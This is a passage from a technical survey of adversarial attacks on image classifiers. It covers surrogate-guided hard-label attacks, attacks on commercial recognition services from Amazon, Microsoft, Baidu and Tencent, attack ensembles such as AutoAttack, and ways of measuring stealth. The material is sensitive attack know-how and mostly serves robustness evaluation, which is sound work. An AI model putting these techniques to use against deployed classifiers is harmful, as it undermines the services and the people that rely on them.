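1. Compute a prior on each surrogate, add the random directions and orthonormalise them all.
2. Use one query per random direction to find the sign of its slope. Add up the signed directions and scale the sum to length 1, which gives a single combined direction.
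3. Measure the slope along each prior and along the combined direction with binary searches.
4. Multiply each of these directions by its slope and add up the results to get the gradient estimate.
5. Turn the ray against this estimate, using a line search to choose the size of the step.

A useless prior has a slope near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the sum. A prior that points the wrong way has a negative slope, which reverses its direction, as in P-RGF. The attack therefore weights the priors without estimating a cosine.

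Ma and colleagues also derived how accurate each estimate is on average. For an image with d colour values, the expected squared cosine between Sign-OPT's estimate and the true gradient is

[ (2/π)(q − 1) + 1 ] / d.

For Prior-OPT with one prior, whose own cosine with the true gradient is a, it is

a² + (1 − a²) · [ (2/π)(q − 2) + 1 ] / (d − 1).

For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 50 directions, Sign-OPT's expected squared cosine is 32.19/3,072, or 0.0105, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.10. Exact slopes along the same directions would give 50/3,072, or 0.0163, so signs achieve almost two thirds of that squared cosine with a small fraction of the queries.

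Replacing one random direction with a prior whose cosine is 0.1 raises the typical cosine to about 0.14, the square root of 0.0202. The prior contributes 0.0100 of that total, and the other 49 directions contribute 0.0102. Prior-Sign-OPT would reach only 0.11 with the same prior.

The comparison overstates Prior-OPT's advantage, though, because it leaves out the binary searches. Prior-OPT runs two per step with one prior. If each takes 20 queries, it uses 49 + 40 = 89 queries per step, while Sign-OPT uses 50. Sign-OPT could match Prior-OPT's accuracy with about 97 random directions, so a prior with a cosine of 0.1 saves only eight queries per step on such a small image.

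The prior saves far more queries on large images, where even a weak prior can replace many random directions. With 150,528 colour values and 200 directions, the same prior raises the typical cosine from 0.029 to 0.104. Sign-OPT would need more than 2,500 queries per step to reach 0.104, compared with about 240 for Prior-OPT. This may be why Prior-OPT did best on ImageNet, while SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT did best on CIFAR-10.

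### Untargeted attacks on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues compared their attacks with 11 others on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the average L2 distortion after 2,000 and 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on a convolutional network and a transformer.

| Attack | Priors | ResNet-101, 2,000 | ResNet-101, 10,000 | Swin Transformer, 2,000 | Swin Transformer, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
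| Sign-OPT | 0 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 1 | 18.7 | 3.0 | 52.9 | 9.3 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 3 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 37.9 | 4.8 |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| Prior-OPT | 3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 | 3.7 |
| Prior-OPT | 5 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 2.6 |

A distortion of 21.2 corresponds to a typical change of about 14 per colour value on the 0–255 scale, and 5.4 to a change of 3.5. On ResNet-101, most of the improvement comes from the first prior, whose surrogate was ResNet-50, a smaller version of the target. Going from three priors to five makes almost no difference.

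ResNet-50 was much less useful against the Swin Transformer, reducing the distortion only from 9.9 to 9.6 after 10,000 queries. Adding ConViT, a transformer, as a second surrogate reduced the distortion to 4.9. ConViT alone reduced it to 5.6, so the choice of surrogate mattered more here than the number of surrogates.

The untargeted version of Prior-OPT can also start with a PGD attack on a surrogate. With one prior, this lowered the distortion on ResNet-101 after 1,000 queries from 18.4 to 4.9, but after 10,000 queries the distortion was almost the same with either start. On Inception-v4, the PGD start was better for the first 3,000 queries and then fell behind, ending at 4.5 compared with 4.0 for the standard start. A PGD start is therefore most useful when few queries are available. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also focuses on the starting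 direction, improving it before using labels to refine the ray.

In most of these tests, the surrogates and the target were trained on the same images. An exception is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. Ma and colleagues turned CLIP into a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories and attacked it using ordinary ImageNet surrogates. They counted an attack as successful if the distortion was below 12.3, or about 8 per colour value. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of the images, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 on 51.4%, and Prior-OPT with five surrogates on 89.8%. This is good evidence that the priors do not depend on shared training data. However, the test included only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which probably favoured the surrogates.

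The results are weaker under an L-infinity norm. On GC ViT, another transformer, Prior-OPT with two surrogates did better than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries, with an average distortion of 0.305 compared with 0.434, but worse after 10,000, at 0.122 compared with 0.098. Prior-Sign-OPT reached 0.079 by then with the same surrogates. The accuracy formulas describe the gradient of an L2 distance, so they do not guarantee the same benefit under L-infinity.

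### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks are harder because the region that the target assigns to one particular class tends to be narrow and isolated. Surrogates are also less reliable here, because a ray that reaches "teapot" on the target may never reach it on the surrogate. The surrogate's distance is then infinite and has no gradient. Ma and colleagues instead compute the prior for whichever class the surrogate assigns just beyond the target's boundary. This prior points towards a mistake on the surrogate, but not necessarily the one the attacker wants.

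On Inception-v4 with two surrogates, Prior-OPT narrowly led Prior-Sign-OPT after 4,000 queries, with an average distortion of 30.3 compared with 31.3. It was slightly behind by 5,000 queries and well behind by 10,000, at 21.4 compared with 16.7. By 20,000 queries, even Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate, had overtaken it. Ma and colleagues suggest that Prior-OPT uses too many queries on binary searches when the priors are poor, while Prior-Sign-OPT uses only one query per prior.

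When Prior-OPT used only ResNet-50's gradient and no random directions, its targeted attacks on GC ViT made almost no progress after the first 1,000 queries and succeeded on 2.3% of images. Sign-OPT, which uses only random directions, reached 61.2% after 20,000 queries. GFCS had a similar weakness without its fallback, but in this test the surrogate's gradient was nearly useless on its own.

An attacker can also make quick early progress without a surrogate. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, start from an image of the wanted class and blend it towards the seed while largely preserving its edges. The idea is that edges help determine the predicted class, so smoother areas can change more before the label does. Averaged over four ImageNet networks, their attack, TEA, needed 251 queries to cut the distance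 to the seed by 60%, while the next fastest attack they tested needed 845. None of the attacks compared used surrogates, so the results do not show whether TEA would beat a hybrid, but they do suggest that an evaluation of targeted hybrids should include a start of this kind. The most recent work on choosing directions for targeted attacks is *GuidedRay* (2026).

### PARS-OPT: looking ahead before estimating

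Prior-OPT improves the gradient estimate but then takes an ordinary downhill step. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, a study by much of the same team, improve the step as well. Their attack uses momentum, a running record m of earlier gradient steps, to predict where the ray is heading. At each step, it does the following:

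1. Mix the current direction θ with m to get a lookahead direction, (1 − c) · θ + c · m, where c lies between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the gradient of g at the lookahead direction, using the same combination of signs and measured slopes as Prior-OPT.
3. Take a small step from the lookahead direction to get the next θ, and update m with a rescaled version of the estimate.

Random directions capture only a small part of the gradient, and the rescaling corrects for this. In the earlier example with 3,072 colour values and 50 directions, the estimate averages 0.0105 times the true gradient, so the attack multiplies it by about 95 before adding it to the momentum. With surrogates, the attack rescales only the part of the estimate that comes from random directions.

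Xu and colleagues call the attack PARS-OPT when it uses surrogates and ARS-OPT when it doesn't. They proved that, for an idealised version, the gap between the current distance and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps. Their corresponding bound for Sign-OPT shrinks more slowly, in proportion to (ln T)/T. Both results assume that g is smooth and convex. The distance to a neural network's boundary need not be smooth or convex, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

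These are the average L2 distortions for Inception-v4. The versions marked S draw their random directions from a coarse 56×56 grid, which leaves far fewer dimensions to search.

| Attack | Surrogates | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 2,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 2 | 37.10 | 4.20 | 49.37 | 10.77 |
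| Prior-OPT | 2 | 13.42 | 3.12 | 42.63 | 17.98 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 0 | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT-S | 2 | 20.52 | 3.45 | 55.28 | 8.33 |

PARS-OPT was the best untargeted attack, but by 10,000 queries it was barely ahead of Prior-OPT. The advantage lasted longer on the Swin Transformer, where PARS-OPT finished at 3.23 and Prior-OPT at 4.90. On CLIP, with two surrogates, PARS-OPT raised the success rate after 10,000 queries from 73.4% to 78.8%.

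In targeted attacks with many queries, the best method used no surrogate. ARS-OPT-S finished at 7.38 on Inception-v4, and adding two surrogates raised this to 8.33. The surrogates helped at first, made no difference at around 10,000 queries and made the result worse after that. On the Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT-S finished at 3.79, compared with 4.80 with two surrogates and 6.90 for PARS-OPT without the coarse grid. As with P-RGF, a coarse grid makes random directions more informative, so a prior adds less. Priors are also weaker in targeted attacks, and each one still requires binary searches.

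For untargeted attacks, the attacker often needs only a small distortion early on, which surrogates clearly provide. For targeted attacks with a budget of 20,000 queries, the evidence favours reducing the number of dimensions over adding surrogates. An attacker could also use surrogates for only the first few thousand queries, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### Attacks on robust models

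As in score-based attacks, surrogates with ordinary training added little when Park and colleagues attacked robust CIFAR-10 models using only labels. At 1,000 queries, SQBA succeeded on 22.5% of images for a robust ResNet-18, compared with 22.1% for HopSkipJump. On the ordinary version of that network, the same surrogate had given SQBA a lead of almost 19 percentage points. On MobileNet-V2, SQBA's lead fell from 10 points for the ordinary version to about 4 for the robust one, where it succeeded on 31.9% of images.

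Ma and colleagues used robust surrogates in their untargeted attacks on robust models, some trained with standard adversarial training and others with TRADES, a variant that balances robustness against accuracy on unaltered images. Prior-OPT with two robust surrogates performed best on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues gave PARS-OPT one robust ResNet-50 as its surrogate, and it performed best on robust ImageNet models, including one trained with a newer method called MIMIR. These comparisons assume that the attacker knows or guesses that the target is robust and can obtain a suitable surrogate.

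### A test on commercial services

The Dispersed Sampling Attack (DSA), introduced by Shen, Li and colleagues in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (2024), stays closer to a transfer attack. It crafts many varied candidates on several surrogates and uses the target's labels to learn which surrogates' candidates transfer best. On an ImageNet network, restricting DSA to an ordinary warm start from a single candidate cut its success rate from 99.1% to 78.6% and raised the average number of queries from 91 to 1,492. When the target returns only labels, trying another transfer candidate can therefore work much better than refining one that has failed.

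DSA also worked when its surrogates were trained on different images than the target. On four ImageNet networks, it succeeded on 96% to 99% of images under an L2 budget and on 82% to 95% under an L-infinity budget.

Shen and colleagues then tested DSA and five earlier attacks on image-recognition services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. Under the L2 budget, DSA succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the service, and averaged 30 to 171 queries. Under the L-infinity budget, it succeeded in 70% to 90% and averaged 108 to 335 queries. No earlier attack exceeded 80% on any service under either budget.

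The Biased Boundary Attack failed every time. The query limit probably explains much of its failure under the L2 budget. In the same study's tests on ImageNet networks, which allowed 4,000 queries, it succeeded on 66% to 89% of images under L2. Judging from the published averages, its successful attacks took about 1,700 to 1,900 queries each, well above the limit for the commercial services.

Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the broad category changed, so swapping one breed of dog for another would not count. This was stricter than Cai and colleagues' test on Google's service, which counted any change in the top label. But Shen and colleagues used only 20 pairs of images, so their 90% success rate means 18 successes, which is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The study is strong evidence that hiding the scores did not protect these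 services, but it gives only a rough idea of how often the attack would succeed.

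## Running several attack methods on the same input

The attacks described so far use surrogates and queries within a single search. Researchers also combine complete attack methods, with or without surrogates. They can run the methods separately and keep any successful result, run them in sequence so that each starts from the previous one's output, or blend the resulting images. Most of this work tests defences, so the attacks are usually white-box. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, use "composition" in a different sense, for attacks in which adversarial examples help to reveal facts about a model's training data.

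### AutoAttack

Many defences have looked robust only because their inventors tested them with a poorly tuned attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves them if too few recent steps have raised the loss, and goes back to the best image found so far.
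2. Targeted APGD-DLR works in the same way with a different loss, and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to each of nine wrong classes.
4. The Square Attack runs its random search for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Testing a robust image takes 1,900 white-box steps (19 runs of 100 steps each) and 5,000 queries.

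The second loss is there because the usual one, cross-entropy, can leave PGD without a direction. If a model gives the true label a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A defence can cause this just by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which changes none of its predictions. The DLR loss is

DLR = −( s_y − max over i ≠ y of s_i ) / ( s_first − s_third ),

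where s_first and s_third are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both halves of the fraction by 10, so the loss stays the same. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD-CE left an accuracy of 89.5%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to zero.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

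### How much a second attack can add

Suppose attack A fools a model on 60 of 100 images and attack B on 50. The number that at least one of them fools is

60 + 50 − (images that both fool).

The overlap can't exceed 50, because B fools only 50 images. It can't be less than 10 either, because the attacks have 110 successes between them on only 100 images. The joint success rate can therefore be anything from 60% to 100%. If the successes were independent, the attacks would share about 30 images and jointly fool about 80. To calculate the actual joint rate, the tester needs each attack's result on every image, because the two average success rates are not enough.

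Different attacks often succeed on mostly the same images, because an image that resists one attack tends to resist others. On Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 model, the best of AutoAttack's four attacks reduced accuracy to 44.28%, and all four together reduced it to 44.04%. The other three therefore succeeded on only 24 more images out of 10,000. They added much more on another defence, where the best attack reduced accuracy to 29.10% and all four together reduced it to 26.93%, a difference of 217 images.

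Counting an image as misclassified if any attempt succeeds is misleading when the model's answers vary at random. A model that mislabels every image 5% of the time, whatever the attacker does, has about a 64% chance of getting an image wrong at least once in 20 tries. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein therefore repeated the tests five times and, for each image, used the attack that did best on average.

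### What a query-only attack reveals

A white-box attacker can do everything a query-only attacker can, so a query-only attack should never beat the best white-box attack. If a query-only attack beats the standard gradient attacks, the model's gradients probably don't point towards the adversarial examples that exist near the input. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A CIFAR-10 defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020 classified 79.3% of unaltered images correctly. FAB fooled it on none of those images, while the two APGD attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%, whereas the original paper had reported 52.4%. On all nine handwritten-digit models in the same study, the Square Attack did at least as well as any of the gradient attacks.

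*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) applies this check to two other defences, CAAA and SODEF, and reports gradient masking in both because query-only attacks were stronger than white-box ones. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the check in reverse. It reports that AutoAttack did about as well as a purely gradient-based attack against two new training methods, and treats this as one sign that the methods do not mask gradients. This inference is weaker, because the query-only attack may have failed too.

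Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that AutoAttack missed most of the defence's vulnerability. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network, using a rule called CrossMax instead of a plain average. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

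Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack for this defence. PGD with 500 steps reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 54.0%. Next, they made a surrogate from the defended model by replacing CrossMax with an average. Images crafted on the surrogate reduced the original model's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random runs reduced it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss function reduced it to 11.3%. The final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 13.8%. These tests used only 100 images, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Passing AutoAttack is therefore a minimum requirement for a defence, as Croce and Hein also say.

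### Attacks in sequence

A warm start is already a sequence of two attacks, since the second begins from the image the first produced. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends this to longer sequences and automatically chooses the attacks, their order and their settings. For L-infinity attacks, each position can hold one of six methods or none, with eight possible strengths and eight possible numbers of steps. This gives (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, possible sequences of three.

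The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with random attack sequences, recombines and alters them over many generations, and favours those that leave the model with low accuracy after few gradient computations. It took the equivalent of three days on one graphics card. The best L-infinity sequence ran an attack aimed at several wrong classes for 50 steps, ran it again for 25, and then ran a Carlini and Wagner attack for 125.

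Mao and colleagues measure the budget from the original image, as in the Hybrid Batch Attack, so they clip the total change before each new attack. In the first version of their study, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so k stages could change a colour value by k times the allowed amount. Some perturbations were ten times too large. In the corrected study, they saved the final images and checked them against the originals with a separate program.

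These are Mao and colleagues' results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255:

| Method | Gradient computations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack | 900 | 50.12% |
| Separate attacks, keeping any success | 800 | 49.58% |
| Sequence | 800 | 49.18% |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25% |

The sequence beat separate attacks that used the same amount of computation by 0.4 points, or 40 images out of 10,000. It also matched AutoAttack with a sixth of the gradient computations, excluding those used in the search for the sequence. On six other CIFAR-10 defences, it beat AutoAttack by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The advantage was larger on an ImageNet model, where the sequence reduced accuracy to 38.3% and AutoAttack to 40.0%. However, Mao and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any intermediate image fooled the model, so part of the sequence's result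 comes from having several attempts per image.

They also adapted the search to transfer attacks. The sequence runs on a surrogate, and the search scores it by the target's accuracy on the resulting images. The attack is hybrid because it uses the target's outputs to select the sequence. With three robust architectures used in turn as surrogate and target, the sequences lowered the target's accuracy by 0.9 to 2.6 points more than the best single attack. Compared with separate attacks, the gain was at most 0.6 points, and in one of six cases the sequence did slightly worse. The search tended to select simple methods such as a single gradient step, which fits the earlier finding that optimizing harder against a surrogate can harm transfer.

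### Blending attacks with DASH

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, average the images from different attacks. Their pool contains ten gradient attacks built for L-infinity or L2 norms, plus the option of leaving the image alone. In each stage, every attack perturbs the current image, and DASH computes

x_next = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_M·x_M,

where x_i is the image from attack i and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The result goes into the next stage, which has its own weights.

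An average of adversarial images need not be adversarial. If one attack raises a colour value by 7 and another lowers it by 7, an equal mixture leaves it unchanged. The weights therefore matter, and DASH learns them by lowering

1.3 · (probability of the true label) + (1 − SSIM).

SSIM, or structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The learning stage needs the model's gradients, but using weights learned on one robust model on another changed the average success rate by no more than about three percentage points.

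The main tests used three stages and 1,000 images from each dataset. This table shows all seven baselines against one robust CIFAR-100 model. The "average" column covers five conditions: the model alone, and the model behind each of four defences that first clean up the image, for example by JPEG compression. SSIM is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Attack | Success, model alone | Success, average | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
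|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 65.2% | 63.7% | 92.1 | 0.017 | 54.9 |
| PI-FGSM++ | 64.4% | 62.2% | 91.1 | 0.020 | 58.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 84.1% | 94.4 | 0.015 | 32.5 |
| AutoAttack | 82.6% | 76.8% | 92.1 | 0.017 | 41.7 |
| DiffPGD | 76.2% | 75.8% | 91.2 | 0.017 | 43.5 |
| DiffAttack | 77.5% | 77.2% | 91.2 | 0.017 | 42.3 |
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.2 | 0.029 | 45.7 |
| DASH | 100% | 99.8% | 94.4 | 0.014 | 41.1 |

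DASH clearly beat the three attacks designed for visual quality, DiffPGD, DiffAttack and AdvAD. Its advantage over the much older Carlini and Wagner attack is narrower than the averages suggest. When the model had no extra defence, both attacks fooled it every time. Their SSIM was almost the same, and Carlini and Wagner had a better FID. DASH did better only when an extra defence cleaned the image. The pattern was similar on three robust CIFAR-10 models. DASH averaged 97% to 100% success on these models and no baseline averaged more than 83%, but Carlini and Wagner had a higher SSIM on all three.

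Nafi and colleagues attribute the different results of the Carlini and Wagner attack and DASH to their objectives. The Carlini and Wagner attack stops pushing the model toward a wrong label once it gives one, while DASH keeps lowering the probability of the true label. This makes the DASH image less similar to the seed image but more likely to still fool the model after compression or denoising.

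These success rates aren't comparable with those for a fixed L-infinity budget. The relevant base attacks were each limited to 7/255, but DASH limits the total change only through SSIM. If each stage measures its limit from its own starting image, three stages could change a colour value by 21/255. The baselines also seem to have had loose limits. AutoAttack fooled the robust CIFAR-10 models more than 70% of the time in this comparison, while attacks at 8/255 fool the strongest such model on RobustBench only about 20% of the time.

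Using two stages instead of one raised the average success rate from 51.9% to 99.5% and lowered the SSIM from 98.5 to 94.6. Nafi and colleagues suggest that the second stage helps the attack escape from poor solutions. Since the similarity also fell, some of the improvement probably came from changing the image more.

DASH images often transferred well between robust CIFAR-100 models. Images crafted on one model fooled two others 89.6% and 79.7% of the time, compared with about 75% for DiffAttack. But with a different surrogate, DASH did slightly worse than AdvAD. Blending four query-only attacks helped much less. On a vision transformer, the blend averaged 71.1% and the best of the four alone averaged 71.0%, and a blend needs the queries of all its members.

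### Mixing colour changes, rotation and noise

Attacks run in sequence may share one perturbation budget, or each may make a different kind of change with its own limit. Mao and colleagues tested two defences that classified nearly 100% of images correctly under artificial fog and similar corruptions, under rotation and shifting, and under noise from a query-only attack. Running these attacks separately on each image and keeping any success would have caused very few misclassifications. But applying fog twice and then adding noise reduced the accuracy of both defences to around zero.

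Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) studied such mixtures more systematically in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combining L-infinity noise with changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Each of these five changes depends on one number, such as a rotation angle between −10 and 10 degrees, which the attack adjusts with PGD. The attack also searches for the most harmful order in which to apply the perturbations. Hue can move all the way round the colour wheel, so the images are often obviously recoloured, although the object usually remains recognisable.

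The table shows the accuracy of three versions of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The noise budget is 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Noise only | Colour and rotation | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| Against noise | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Against the mixture | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Training against noise did not protect the model from the mixture, and it made the model more vulnerable to colour changes and rotation than ordinary training did. Training against the mixture helped considerably, but the full mixture still fooled the model on most images. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images and under noise alone. The true accuracy under the mixture may be lower than reported, because the mixture's noise came from ten steps of PGD, while the noise-only column uses the stronger AutoAttack.

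The five colour and rotation changes, applied separately, reduced the noise-trained model's accuracy by 16.2, 2.2, 10.0, 7.1 and 7.5 points. If no two of them had fooled the model on the same image, their union would have reduced accuracy by 43.0 points, from 87.0% to 44.0%. Stacking all five reduced it to 21.3%, so at least 22 images in every 100 resisted each change alone but not the combination. This is partly because the combination can use the full range of every change at once.

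The order of the attacks also matters. On ImageNet, changing the contrast and then adding noise fooled a noise-trained model on 58.2% of the images it had classified correctly, while the reverse order fooled it on 48.8%. Noise crafted last fits the final image, whereas a contrast change made after the noise can disturb that noise. The model trained against the mixture was less sensitive to order.

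Hsiung and colleagues also compared how AutoAttack and two versions of their own attack ranked the ten best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. AutoAttack's ranking had correlations of only 0.36 and 0.38 with the other two, which the team takes as a sign that tests with noise alone are incomplete. But the correlation between the two versions' rankings was even lower, at 0.16, so some of the disagreement may come from ranking models that are nearly equal.

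### Combined success and a fixed budget

If every attack stays within the same perturbation budget, the combined success rate is sound evidence about the model, because each success is an actual image that the model gets wrong, no matter which method found it. The rate can still be too low, as the CrossMax example shows, but it can't be too high unless the attacks have a bug or the model's output is random.

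The combined figure is much weaker evidence about what one attacker can do. Someone who can only query a model cannot run three of AutoAttack's four attacks. On Mądry and colleagues' model, the fourth, Square Attack, left accuracy at 53.1% when run alone, nine points above the combined figure. An attacker who gets one attempt and no feedback has to choose a method in advance, so their success rate is that of a single method.

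Query limits also add up. If attacks A and B can each use up to 1,000 queries per image, their joint success rate applies to an attacker who can make up to 2,000. To see whether combining them helps, the tester should compare the combination with A alone at a limit of 2,000 queries. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries would have to divide them between A and B, and might do worse than with A alone.

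Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give the whole combination of attacks a single query budget. They count every forward or backward pass through the model as a query, so the counts assume white-box access. Each attack in their pool looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. They measure results against the "attack frontier", the smallest such perturbation that any attack finds for each image. They build the combination step by step, each time adding the attack or the extra running time that moves the result furthest toward the frontier per additional query. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 queries out of a possible 1,000, because running them for longer rarely helps.

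Under an L2 norm, a combination limited to 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of 13 models not used to design the combination. Under L-infinity, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of the 13. The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool, so a better attack may exist even when a combination reaches the frontier.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed by choosing or improving the attacks in the combination. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, which automatically builds combinations from AutoAttack's component attacks. *SDM* (2026) reports a single attack that was on average only 0.25% weaker than AutoAttack and used 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing AutoAttack's APGD attacks with it made the combination 0.41% stronger.

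Even a very strong combination of attacks measures robustness incompletely if it uses only one perturbation budget, because one model may be more robust to small changes and another to large ones. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from RobustBench's usual L2 budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking.

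## How stealth is measured and what it costs

Staying within a perturbation budget does not make an attack stealthy. Papers that use the word may mean any of four things:

- People who look at the image do not notice the change.
- An automatic detector does not single the image out.
- The attack makes few queries in total.
- The attack makes few flagged queries, meaning queries that the target classifies as the bad content it exists to catch.

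Visibility and detectability depend on the finished image, while the two query counts depend on how the attacker found it. An attack can do well on one measure and badly on another. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared four attacks. The Square Attack was among the fastest to find an adversarial image, but both people and software spotted its images most easily.

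### Why a norm is a poor measure of visibility

Two perturbations with the same L-infinity and L2 norms can differ in how easy they are to see. Raising every colour value in a photograph of a clear sky by 8 makes the sky slightly brighter, which few people would notice without seeing both versions. Raising a random half of the values by 8 and lowering the rest by 8 adds grain, which is easier to see.

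*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples of image changes whose norm does not match how visible they are. A slight rotation is almost impossible to notice, but it has a large norm because most pixels take on the value of a neighbour. Removing a few important edges can change what people see, even though the change has a small norm.

Experiments with people support this objection. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested which measures match the point at which people first notice a difference between two images. No pixel norm did, nor did SSIM or distances between a neural network's internal representations. The 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes and takes the cube root, came closest, but its results still varied considerably.

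A year later, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported a much better result for LPIPS, which also uses a network's internal features. When the network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgments of adversarial images. The images came from seven kinds of attack, including recolouring and small spatial distortions, each at three strengths. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a measure can rank attacks well by average visibility without predicting when a person will notice a change in a particular image.

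### What LPIPS and NIQE measure

To calculate LPIPS, researchers run the original image x and the altered image x′ through the same trained network and compare the outputs of several layers:

LPIPS(x, x′) = sum over layers l of the average over positions of ‖ w_l · (F_l(x) − F_l(x′)) ‖².

Here F_l is the output of layer l, scaled to length 1 at each position. The weights w_l come from training on human judgments of which images look more alike. A score of 0 means the network's features are identical for both images.

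NIQE, the natural image quality evaluator, needs only the altered image. It measures how each pixel's brightness differs from its surroundings, then compares the statistics of these differences with those of undistorted photographs. A lower score means the image looks more like an ordinary photograph. NIQE does not measure whether the content has changed, so a clean photograph of a bus could score well even if the original showed a cat.

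LPIPS and NIQE can rank attacks differently by visibility. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer attacks with a budget of 16/255. PGD images were closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.155 compared with 0.293 for OPS, a much stronger recent attack. But the OPS images had more natural statistics, with a NIQE of 6.75 compared with 8.29 for PGD.

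Dai and colleagues report nine measures for this reason, and warn that an attacker can optimise an image to score well on any one of them. DASH, for example, maximises SSIM while learning its weights, so SSIM alone is not a neutral test of how visible its perturbations are. Measures for text, such as perplexity (how improbable a passage is under a language model), have similar limits.

### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

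Attacks usually succeed more often with larger perturbations, so comparing visibility at a fixed perturbation budget can favour a weak attack. At a budget of 16/255, PGD was less visible than OPS by most of the nine measures, but its average success rate was only 32%, compared with 96% for OPS. An attacker satisfied with 32% could run OPS with a much smaller budget.

Dai and colleagues therefore varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 on 1,000 ImageNet-like images and plotted each attack's success rate against its visibility. An attack is on the Pareto frontier if no other attack is less visible at the same success rate. At budgets small enough to match PGD's 32% success rate, the stronger transfer attacks were also less visible than PGD. To reach a success rate of about 50%, MI-FGSM, an older attack, needed a budget of 22/255, while the recent MDCSMEF needed only 6/255.

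The difference was also large among attacks designed for stealth. The next table compares five attacks at a success rate of about 63%, all using a vision transformer as the surrogate. ST is Dai and colleagues' method, which they add to an existing attack.

| Attack | How it tries to reduce visibility | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | Uses a model of what people just notice | 0.320 | 8.23 |
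| TESSER | Smooths the perturbation | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | Concentrates on regions that matter for classification | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | Penalises the largest changes | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with ST | Penalises the largest changes | 0.042 | 4.83 |
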